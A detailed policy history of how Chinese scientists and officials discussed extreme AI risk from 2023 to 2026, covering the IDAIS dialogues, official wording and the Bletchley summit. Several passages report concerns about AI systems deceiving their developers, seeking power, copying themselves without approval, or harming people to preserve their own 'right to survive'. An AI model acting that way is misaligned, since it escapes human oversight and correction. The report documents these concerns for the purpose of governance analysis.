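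The group also published the statement for Chinese readers, in wording that is, if anything, stronger than the English. The English says that AI "may pose" an existential risk, whereas the Chinese uses *jiang* (将), which normally means "will". The Chinese also says explicitly that developers need the regulator's approval, while the English says only that they should satisfy the regulator.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were more restrained in their own statements in the press release. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao spoke of working together as a global community for "the safe progress of AI", and Zhang Ya-Qin called for heavy investment in safety research.

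Some coverage overstated the proposals. According to a press report quoted in *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the group wanted an international regulator. In the statement, the group asked only for "an international coordination process". Several of the Chinese academics going to Bletchley had signed the statement, according to the same report.

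### The signers' ties to the government

| Signer | Post | Known ties to the state | Joint warnings signed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean at Tsinghua, former president of Baidu | State university | Extinction statement, October paper, Ditchley Park |
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua, Turing Award winner | State university | October paper, Ditchley Park |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State academy, national AI governance committee | Pause letter, extinction statement, Ditchley Park |
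| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua | National AI governance committee, adviser to the State Council | October paper |
| Gao Qiqi | Dean, East China University of Political Science and Law | National AI governance committee | October paper |
| Zhang HongJiang | Chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | Government-backed laboratory | Ditchley Park |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor at Tsinghua | State university | Extinction statement |
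| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Party-run college | Extinction statement |

The committee in the table advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. Concordia AI lists Xue and Gao as members, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also lists Zeng Yi. Xue chaired the committee in 2021, when it published ethical norms that called for AI to always be under human control. That principle was therefore already in an official Chinese document when Xue signed a paper about losing control of AI two years later. The paper added the claim that failure to keep control could wipe out humanity and the proposal that governments should be able to halt development.

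Xue also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He and Gao have the closest formal ties to the government among the eight, and both signed only the October paper that year, not the extinction statement or the Ditchley Park statement. The scientists who spoke most about extinction, Yao and Zeng Yi, were more independent of the ministries, though Zeng Yi sat on the same committee.

Yao made his strongest known remarks later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He said that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, as Singer and colleagues report. He thought the destruction might come from the nature of the machines or from people who misused them. That same year, Xi sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work, so Yao had clearly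 not lost the leadership's favour over his warnings abroad in 2023.

### Did officials approve the signatures?

Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that the October paper had surprised some observers. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told them that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands. He said he would not be surprised if the authors had "already cleared what they were going to do with some officials".

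Drexel acknowledged that this was a guess. The guess was about the paper of 24 October, but the reasoning applies equally to the Ditchley Park statement a week later.

The guess is still reasonable. Deans at Chinese state universities normally need permission for work trips abroad, so somebody in authority probably knew that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were going to England to discuss the dangers of AI with foreigners. Xue and Gao advised the science ministry, and one of its vice-ministers was about to represent China at Bletchley. It would have been strange for them to publish a paper on the summit's main subject a week before it opened without mentioning it to anyone at the ministry. When *Science* published a revised version of the paper in May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Tsinghua's school of public policy put a full Chinese translation on its website, which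 also supports the guess.

But an official who knows about a statement and does not object has not necessarily endorsed it, let alone ordered it. The Ditchley Park statement itself suggests that the government did not write it. Its signatories wanted to register open-source copies of powerful models and to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous one, which is close to impossible once anyone can download it. The day after it was published, the Chinese vice-minister at Bletchley defended the open release of AI models. If the scientists had been at Ditchley Park to build support for the vice-minister's position, they would probably have left those proposals out.

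Other proposals were closer to Chinese practice. China already required companies to register certain algorithms and submit to security reviews, but Concordia AI observed that these rules did not deal with the dangers of frontier models. The scientists were asking the government to apply familiar tools to those dangers, which made the statement easier for officials to tolerate, and perhaps to borrow from later.

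Drexel also offered two explanations for official approval, if the authors had received it. Chinese officials might really be worried about advanced AI, or they might see other advantages in joining the discussion, "at the very least" some time for China to work on its own AI. Seeking those advantages would take little effort from the government, which could let a few professors sign, see how foreigners responded, and say if necessary that the professors had spoken for themselves.

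Singer and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the scientists and the state influenced each other. They interviewed dozens of people and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media articles and Party documents. They explain that academics in China are often the main channel through which new policy ideas reach the leadership, and that many advise senior Party figures. University presidents are generally Party officials, so research tends to stay in line with national goals. Singer and colleagues regard Yao, Xue, Zeng Yi and a few others as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until the government takes it up. Some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophe since the late 2010s, well before Beijing had a diplomatic use for the subject.

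On this account, the scientists were trying to persuade their own government, and foreign statements helped them. A warning signed by Turing Award winners from several countries was harder to dismiss as one professor's odd idea. This seems the most plausible reading of 2023, though it relies partly on interviews, and people in a small field have some reason to exaggerate their influence on the state.

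Singer and colleagues are cautious about how far the scientists succeeded. They describe the safety group as a minority in Chinese AI policy, which remained focused on development and competitiveness. When some of the group's members founded a national safety body in 2025, the government supported it, probably more to take part in global discussions than because officials shared the scientists' fears.

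The number of signatures probably understates the concern among Chinese researchers. In a September 2023 survey of research on AI agents, a group at Fudan University wrote that agents more intelligent than humans might "attempt to seize control of the world". On 30 October several senior scientists, including Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, released a long survey of methods for keeping AI in line with human intentions. Neither Gao Wen nor the Fudan researchers signed the October warnings. Discussing a danger in a technical paper is safer than signing a public demand, so a scientist who does only the first may be just as worried.

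The government did use at least one of the signers to represent Chinese expertise abroad. After Bletchley, Britain asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. Zeng Yi sat on its expert advisory panel, whose members were nominated by governments and international organisations, so Beijing had presumably put him forward. Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both him and Yao among its contributors. Beijing was evidently comfortable with Zeng's role even though he had warned of extinction at the Security Council. But his appointment came after he signed the 2023 warnings, and it doesn't show that he signed them on the government's behalf.

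### From Ditchley Park to London

The dialogue that began at Ditchley Park continued, and for a while it drew in more people from the Chinese AI world. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the website of the series (IDAIS), lists four signatories based in mainland China for the first meeting, 13 for the second, in Beijing in March 2024, and 12 for the third, in Venice that September. Meeting in Beijing made it easier for local people to attend, but that does not fully explain the increase, because the number hardly fell in Venice.

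The signatories also came to include company executives. In Beijing, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, which develops large language models, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, supported a set of red lines. These would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Such limits could restrict the companies' own products, so the two men's signatures meant more than a professor's. Neither signed in Venice, though Zhipu's chief scientist did.

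Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security centre at Tsinghua, also joined in Beijing. Although retired from the ministry, she was much closer to Chinese diplomacy than anyone at Ditchley Park had been, and on at least one subject her views were closer to the government's. She had signed a consensus statement with Bengio, but it did not commit her to his view of open-source models, a technology in which Chinese companies were strong. In a newspaper article in February 2025, Singer and colleagues note, she defended these models and challenged his warnings about them.

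On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to IDAIS. The organisers do not name these officials, whose enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. Still, the meeting shows that Lao Mein was too pessimistic about access. Lao Mein had expected no Chinese scientist to raise an AI treaty with the Politburo, but within a year Chinese scientists were discussing existential risk with officials alongside Americans and Canadians.

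The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive their developers. Participants wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, and they wanted an international body to help verify red lines. They met senior officials again, as well as executives of Chinese technology companies. Later that year, some of the Chinese participants backed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

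The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the statement in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The main subject had shifted from machines escaping control to people using them for attacks. The signatories expected that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with very few resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year, and that help with biological weapons would follow. The statement mentioned loss of control near the end, as one of the wider dangers ahead.

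This may have made it easier for governments to agree, since neither Beijing nor Washington wants criminals to be able to shut down its hospitals or power grid. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Not everything they asked for suited China. They wanted legally binding thresholds above which a model would have to be tested and its release might have to wait. They thought such delays were especially important for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. By 2026 the best of those models were Chinese.

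The group does not seem to have grown much after 2024. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the Chinese signers, the same two who had convened the first meeting. The leadership's language did change. In July 2026 Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, was collecting encouraging statements and so would have left out discouraging ones. Xi may have taken the phrase from the scientists, although Chinese officials had been writing about human control of AI since 2021.

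## What did Chinese leaders and diplomats say about AI danger in 2023?

In the spring and summer of 2023, Chinese leaders and diplomats said that AI carried risks, people had to keep control of it and terrorists might misuse it. Their main statements did not mention that it could wipe out humanity, and there is no sign that any leader or ministry answered the pause letter or the extinction statement. Most of their phrases were several years old. Their meaning is hard to determine because the Chinese words for "safe" and "controllable" can refer to concerns about runaway machines, foreign suppliers or banned opinions.

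### The Politburo on general AI

On 28 April, a month after the pause letter made headlines, the Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy. The published summary contained one sentence on AI, which mentioned artificial general intelligence. Jiang and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that no earlier Politburo statement had mentioned it.

English translations differ in how worried they make the leaders sound. The official version in China Daily's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) says "remaining on high alert against risks", while Jiang and Feng's says only "take risk prevention into account". The Chinese wording falls between the two. It uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视, "attach importance to"), for developing general AI and for preventing risks, so both get equal emphasis, though development comes first.

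The Politburo did not specify the risks. Its sentence about them appears in a passage on industrial policy, right after a sentence on electric cars, charging stations and power grids. Its term for the technology, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either a machine that matches people at every mental task or a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT. A month later, Beijing's city government used the term mostly in the second sense in a plan to support large models.

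Xi spoke about AI a week after the meeting, and Pan quoted his call for a "holistic, advanced, and harm-free" industrial system in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*. "Harm-free" is a translation of *anquan*, and in a speech on industry it most likely meant that foreign governments should not be able to cut off China's supplies. In June Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who later went to Bletchley, suggested at a Beijing conference that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to a report that the American think tank CSIS published as *科学技术部党组成员、副部长吴朝晖:脑机智能、人机协同是人工智能的重要发展方向*. Both men were talking mainly about economic opportunity.

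### The National Security Commission on 30 May

Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission on the day the extinction statement appeared. The official summary, Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), mentions AI once, in a list of tasks. Officials were to "maintain political security, improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", build an early-warning system for threats to national security, and strengthen security law and education.

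"Political security" means above all the security of Party rule. A heading in *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, puts political security first among all kinds of security. The white paper's chapter on what security work supports begins with the Party's hold on power and ends with emerging fields. The Chinese summary of the 2023 meeting by Xinhua, the state news agency, *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议强调 加快推进国家安全体系和能力现代化 以新安全格局保障新发展格局* (2023), runs "network", "data" and "artificial intelligence" together without punctuation. Officials seem to have grouped AI with the other technologies that carry information.

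The shared date was a coincidence. The commission met in the afternoon, Beijing time, which was the middle of the night at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The commission also approved two policy documents, on early warning and security education, which officials must have drafted well beforehand.

Western reporters nevertheless drew different conclusions from the meeting. The Associated Press reported that the Party had "warned of the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence". Bloomberg called it the latest attempt to tighten Beijing's control over information networks. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* discussed the meeting alongside the extinction statement and quoted the Beijing Youth Daily, an official newspaper, on the Party's wish to assess potential risks and ensure the "safety, reliability, and ability to control AI".

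The newspaper apparently attributed an old instruction to the new meeting. The sentence it quoted sounds like an answer to the scientists, but it is missing from Xinhua's summary and matches almost word for word what Xi told the Politburo at a study session on AI in October 2018. Bloomberg's interpretation fits the commission's own words better.

### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

At the Security Council meeting on 18 July, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave the country's fullest statement on AI before the autumn. He spoke after Zeng Yi had warned the Council of human extinction, and he thanked Zeng and Jack Clark for their insights. The UN Security Council's Chinese record, *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), contains the speech as he gave it.

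Zhang Jun proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. On ethics, he said that AI's effects might exceed human understanding and that rules had to stop it from becoming a runaway horse. On safety, he asked countries to set up warning systems, test AI throughout its life cycle, and prevent both "risks beyond human control" and killing by autonomous machines. He said people had to be able to press a "stop key" (停止键) at critical moments. He also told leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious consequences.

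The English record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), translates Zhang Jun's "stop key" as "pause button". Zhang was not endorsing the pause letter, published less than four months earlier, though that translation could suggest he was. The English text issued by the Chinese side says "stop button", according to the copy in a database of AI policy documents (AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023)). A stop button switches off one system that is going wrong, but does not halt the training of new ones across an industry. Zhang's advice to companies came closer to a call for restraint, but it put little burden on China because the leading companies in July 2023 were American.

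He was blunter about the United States. When discussing fairness, he attacked developed countries that build "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstruct the technology of others. The UN's translators wrote "certain developed countries" and the Chinese side wrote "a certain developed country"; the original Chinese (个别发达国家) could mean one country or several. A few lines later he opposed "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the phrase American officials used for their policy of guarding a few technologies closely. Both English versions replace it with "exclusive clubs", so English readers miss how directly he was criticizing the export controls.

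State media played down the passage on human control, at least in their headlines. China Daily headlined its report *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance* (Zhang, 2023). Global Times used one of Xi's foreign policy slogans in its headline, *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future*.

Other speakers mentioned extinction or something close to it. Guterres reminded the Council that the makers of generative AI had themselves warned of existential risks. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted governments to negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of such a risk emerged. But neither the American representative nor the British foreign secretary mentioned extinction in his speech. The American also did not discuss losing control of AI, apart from asking that military AI operate under a human chain of command. Of the three governments,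 China's was the most explicit about the need to be able to stop an AI system.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* took Ambassador Zhang Jun's remarks on human control as a sign that the Chinese government knew and worried about extreme risks, but expressed uncertainty about whether any government would act on those risks. There is good evidence that the Chinese government knew about them, since Zhang had just listened to Zeng Yi. Whether his remarks also show worry depends on what he meant by his key words.

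### What "safe" and "controllable" can mean

English speakers usually distinguish AI safety (preventing accidents and harmful behaviour) from AI security (protection from spies, hackers and other enemies). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so a translator has to choose each time. The English record of Zhang Jun's speech uses "safety" where he calls *anquan* the bottom line and "security" where he wants to balance it with scientific development.

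The same Chinese word can be translated as "safety" or "security", which can mislead people who read only the English. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang noted that the official English version of Xi's October initiative used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety", and thought Beijing might be moving towards more practical concerns. However, the Chinese word had not changed. The government may have chosen the new translation deliberately, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

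"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) doesn't specify who is in control. In the 2021 ethical norms from Xue Lan's committee, it meant control by humans, who were to have the right to suspend an AI system at any time. But when China's banking regulator told banks in late 2014 to buy computer equipment that was *anquan kekong* (安全可控, "safe and controllable"), foreign suppliers understood that it wanted Chinese suppliers to replace them. Zhang Jun used the same phrase as the title of his second principle.

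Control can also mean control over what a model writes. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued security requirements for generative AI that list incitement to overthrow the socialist system among the main risks. Companies must suspend users who try to extract forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. In the same document, the committee tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Both kinds of risk fall under *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security".

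Three phrases from 2023 show how far the interpretations can diverge:

| Official phrase | As a concern about runaway AI | As a concern about political stability |
|---|---|---|
| "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence" (National Security Commission) | Find dangerous models and stop them | Supervise the information that models give the public |
| "safety is the bottom line that must be upheld" (Zhang Jun) | Nobody should use a system that people cannot control | No technology may threaten public order or the Party |
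| "risks beyond human control" must not occur (Zhang Jun) | No system should escape correction | No rumour or unrest spread by AI should get out of hand |

The commission's phrase more naturally refers to political stability, because "political security" comes right before it. The bottom line could have either meaning. The last phrase is the best evidence of concern about the machines themselves, since Zhang Jun spoke of control by humankind (*renlei*, 人类) and not by the state. But he wanted to keep "risks" within human control, a vaguer word than "systems", and he turned next to machines that kill on their own, so he may have been thinking mainly of weapons. That November, a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense asked for AI weapon systems to remain under human control forever, in *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023).

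### No answer to the letters

Foreign Ministry spokespeople take questions on most working days, so they could easily have responded to the Western warnings. The pause letter made headlines on 29 March. The next day's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 30, 2023* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), does not mention the letter. On 31 March the ministry answered a question about Japanese limits on exports of chip-making tools, but the letter again did not come up.

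Transcripts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also contain no question about the extinction statement. On 31 May a Reuters reporter asked the ministry about Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter and was in Beijing meeting ministers, but the question was about his schedule. On 1 June the ministry responded to American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI. The ministry sometimes leaves sensitive questions out of its transcripts, but it had little reason to omit one on this subject, so probably nobody asked.

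The foreign ministry's silence on the open letters is weak evidence of indifference, because a foreign ministry has no duty to answer private citizens abroad. The silence is slightly better evidence that Beijing did not see the letters as an American trick. When asked about chip tools and investment, spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States and its partners of turning technology into a weapon, but she did not include the pause letter in her complaint, though she easily could have.

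The closest thing to an official reply came in July, in response to Musk. He had told two American congressmen that China was interested in international cooperation on AI, and that he had argued for regulation in his meetings in China. Global Times' *China 'willing' to enhance talks on global AI governance after Musk's remarks* (2023) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, as saying China was willing to discuss "the security governance of artificial intelligence" and help set up an international mechanism. Wang, who did not mention a pause or extinction, was repeating a February policy paper on Xi's Global Security Initiative, issued a month before the pause letter.

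State media spoke more openly than the ministry. China Daily supported the pause and Global Times printed Zeng Yi's speech, but neither act committed the government to anything.

### Official wording beside the Western warnings

| Subject | Western warnings | Chinese official statements, April to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The pause letter asks whether to risk losing control of civilisation | Zhang Jun wants people to be able to stop a system |
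| Misuse | Clark told the Security Council that AI could help make biological weapons | Zhang Jun warned of misuse by terrorists and extremists |
| Extinction | The extinction statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war | No mention |
| A pause in training | The pause letter asks for at least six months | No mention |
| Development | The pause letter looks forward to AI's benefits once systems are safe | The Politburo puts it before preventing risks |
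| Access for poorer countries | In neither letter | One of Zhang Jun's five principles |
| Each country's right to its own rules | In neither letter | Zhang Jun wants rules to fit "national conditions" |

Huang found that the additions in the last two rows, "national conditions" and the complaint about "malicious obstruction", had already appeared in a paper on AI ethics that the Foreign Ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022. In October 2023 the government went further and made national sovereignty a separate principle.

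In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by influential people in the two countries about the most serious dangers of AI. They concluded that leading technical figures and policymakers in both countries had acknowledged extreme risks. For the Chinese statements, they started with the term for general AI, which led them to others such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They favoured statements by officials and by senior academics likely to advise officials, and Durgin translated those that had no English version.

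The paper's examples support this conclusion better for Chinese scientists than for Chinese leaders. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety, four come from researchers, three from the TC260 standards document, and none from a diplomat or a member of the Politburo. Computer scientists at Peking University expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to end in catastrophe by default. Zeng Yi imagined a superintelligence looking at people as people look at ants. Four of the five Chinese quotations on governance come from the government's October initiative and cover testing, international institutions and fair access. Three of the five American quotations on safety come from members of Congress, including Representative Don Beyer, who said the country must not ignore "the end of humanity".

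Wasil and Durgin describe the limits of their method. They looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so the collection cannot show how common such views were or how many people rejected them. They did not search systematically and had no access to private discussions, which matters more for China, where leaders rarely share their thinking publicly. Much of the material also dates from after the Bletchley summit. The study is a useful record of what people could say in public by 2024, and it shows that Chinese experts used extinction language that their leaders avoided.

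### Western alarm or an older agenda?

The case that officials were echoing the West depends mostly on timing. The Politburo first mentioned general AI a month after the pause letter. On 26 May Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI, and Concordia AI believed he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to do so publicly. Li spoke at a state-backed forum to which Xi had sent a letter of congratulations, so the language of the Western warnings was evidently acceptable at an official event. Less than two months later Zhang Jun talked about risks beyond human control.

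But the worries that ChatGPT had already caused in Beijing explain the Politburo's interest at least as well as the letter does. Officials would have wanted to develop general AI and guard against its risks even if nobody in the West had mentioned extinction.

Most of the wording predated 2023. Xi had asked for safe, reliable and controllable AI in 2018, and the 2021 norms gave people the right to suspend a system, which is similar to Zhang Jun's stop key. To show that China's interest in the subject was not new, Zhang Jun pointed to two earlier Chinese papers on AI and to a meeting on emerging technologies that China had hosted for Council members in 2021. At the same session, Brazil's ambassador asked the Council not to "overly securitize" AI by concentrating the discussion there. Zhang Jun raised no such objection and invited the Council to study AI in conflicts.

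An older agenda may have covered more than censorship and Party rule. In 2020, three years before the pause letter, Fang Binxing, best known as the chief designer of the "Great Firewall" that blocks foreign websites, warned that AI systems might one day harm people to protect their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin include the remark among their Chinese examples. Officials who spoke of human control in 2023 may have meant it literally, without having learned the idea from the letter's Western signatories.

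On balance, nearly all of the official vocabulary came from the older agenda, while ChatGPT and the Western warnings gave officials new occasions to use it. Britain chose the subject of the Council meeting at which Zhang Jun spoke. Much of the vocabulary has lasted. Xi combined self-reliance with risk monitoring again at a Politburo study session in April 2025, which CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) identifies as the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still objecting to a technology "dominated by contest and rivalry" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). One later addition was "loss of control", which Xi used in July 2026. The phrase did not appear in the 2023 statements by the Politburo, the National Security Commission or Zhang Jun.

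## What did China agree to at Bletchley Park?

At Bletchley Park, China agreed that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm and that governments should study the danger together. It also supported an international scientific report on the subject. The text it accepted is not legally binding and lets each government decide what to do. China had no part in the summit's most practical result, a plan to test new models before release.

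### The disputed invitation

Britain first described the summit as one for "like-minded countries", according to a Financial Times report copied by Today in the Markets. On 19 September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, announced that Britain had invited China too. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* (2023) reported his argument that nobody could contain the risks of AI if one of its leading players was absent. A month later the technology department repeated the argument in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *China* (2023). The department called the invitation "in our national interest" and said it wanted to discuss dangers such as biological and cyber attacks.

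In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he had invited China because there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He quoted the extinction statement, then said that people did not need to lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen. He wanted the summit to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks and an expert panel modelled on the one for climate change. To support these aims, China would have to accept that a threat existed, but no Chinese company would have to stop or change anything.

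Prestige probably played some part in Britain's decision to invite China. Several G7 leaders were not going to attend, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) argued that China's presence would help Britain assert a role in governing AI worldwide.

Sunak's critics were mostly in his own party. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported that Liz Truss, his predecessor, had written to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. According to *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023), Truss said that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with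 China made Britain look weak.

Another Conservative critic of Beijing, Bob Seely, disagreed with them. He told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news", but that China might find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way. Jonathan Berry, a technology minister, addressed that worry in City AM's *UK minister*. He said the summit would cover safety but not innovations in AI, which Britain would share only with allies. "This is about ensuring the safety of our species," he said.

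The American ambassador in London distanced the United States from Britain's invitation to China, saying, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US," NDTV reported. President Biden's science adviser called the invitation a "terrific idea", a remark that a Chinese newspaper repeated.

A week before the summit, British ministers still did not know whether China would come. China had accepted, but the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said "you wait and see who actually turns up at these events". Sunak would not promise "with 100 per cent certainty" that China would attend.

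Just before the summit opened, Global Times' editorial *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023) cited British reports that a vice-minister would attend with diplomats, companies and academics. It said a global summit without the world's largest market for AI applications would be "ironic", and presented China's attendance as generous given the opposition from Truss and others. It also said AI needed a steering wheel and brakes so that it did not become "a new tool of hegemony for some major countries".

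### Wu Zhaohui's delegation and speech

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, led China's delegation. He dealt with research policy and ranked below the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission, who both came on the second day.

The Chinese guests from outside government came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, attended. The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), put the Academy under "academia and civil society", although it is a state body.

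Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November, sharing the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department had widened the chip controls two weeks earlier. He called for stronger management of technological risks and for AI to remain under human control. Both points came from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wu cited. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, headlined its report *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

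Much of the rest of the speech was about who gets to build and use AI. Wu asked for developing countries to have more say in governing it. He said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. The analyst Bill Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that he took this as a reference to the American export controls. Wu also wanted countries to make AI "available to the public on open source terms", according to the South China Morning Post.

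No report of the speech quotes Wu on extinction or catastrophe. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) comes closest, reporting that the delegation described AI governance as a matter with "a bearing on the fate of all of humanity". That line stresses the importance of the subject without specifying what might go wrong.

Later that day, Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who had signed the scientists' statement published the day before, chaired a much more specific discussion, a roundtable on sudden jumps in what AI can do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that officials discussed with each chair, records points from the roundtable. One was that developers should not rush safety tests because a model promises great benefits. Another was that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous abilities once it is out, which "merits particular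 concern". The summary may not give Zeng Yi's own opinion, but the point about open models is hard to reconcile with Wu's call for open release a few hours earlier.

### Was China there on the second day?

China took part on the second day, though probably not in the filmed meeting. Forrest and Devlin had reported a week earlier that Britain would invite Chinese officials only to the first day. On 1 November Dowden told Bloomberg that "like-minded countries" would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

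The next day Britain published the names of the "like-minded" governments that Sunak was meeting. China was not among them, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he avoided the question and said he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

On 3 November, however, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) first reported this, and The Japan Times (2023) ran the same report. The ministry told reporters to ask the British why Wu had been missing from the public events. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

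Most of the confusion comes from two meetings held in parallel on 2 November, both listed in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023). Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, brought her "international counterparts" back together to agree next steps. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments and organisations in Sunak's first session were the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore online.

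Wu's ministry was the natural counterpart of Donelan's department, so he was most likely in her meeting. Reuters described only Sunak's meeting, which made it sound as if Britain had concealed Chinese attendance at the leaders' session. Neither government has confirmed which meeting Wu attended, and Dowden chaired another discussion that day.

The outcome of the day also suggests that China was in Donelan's meeting, since it could hardly have agreed to that outcome if its delegation had left the night before. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the digital ministers committed to working together on a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which Yoshua Bengio would lead. All the countries at the summit welcomed the report, and Sunak said that each had promised to nominate experts.

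### The agreement on testing

Sunak's meeting produced a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments that backed it were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Ten companies also took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of these companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent sent people to the summit.

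The participants agreed that someone other than the developer should test frontier models for dangerous abilities before and after release. Each government would ensure that models developed in its own country were tested this way and, where it safely could, share the results with other countries where the models would be used. The governments also planned to work towards common testing methods, and Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to be ready in time for the next generation of models.

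This was a smaller step than British ministers suggested. The Chair's Summary says that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" before release, but the statement says they "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and makes what governments "plan" to do depend on their circumstances. The statement sets no deadline for governments and no penalty for a company that releases an untested model.

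Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the proposal. That wording implies that China had a choice, but no published account shows that Britain asked it to join. The proposal refers to cooperation between governments "with aligned interests" and to tests for threats to national security, terms that did not fit relations between the United States and China in 2023. China's absence from it is therefore weak evidence that China was unwilling to have its models tested.

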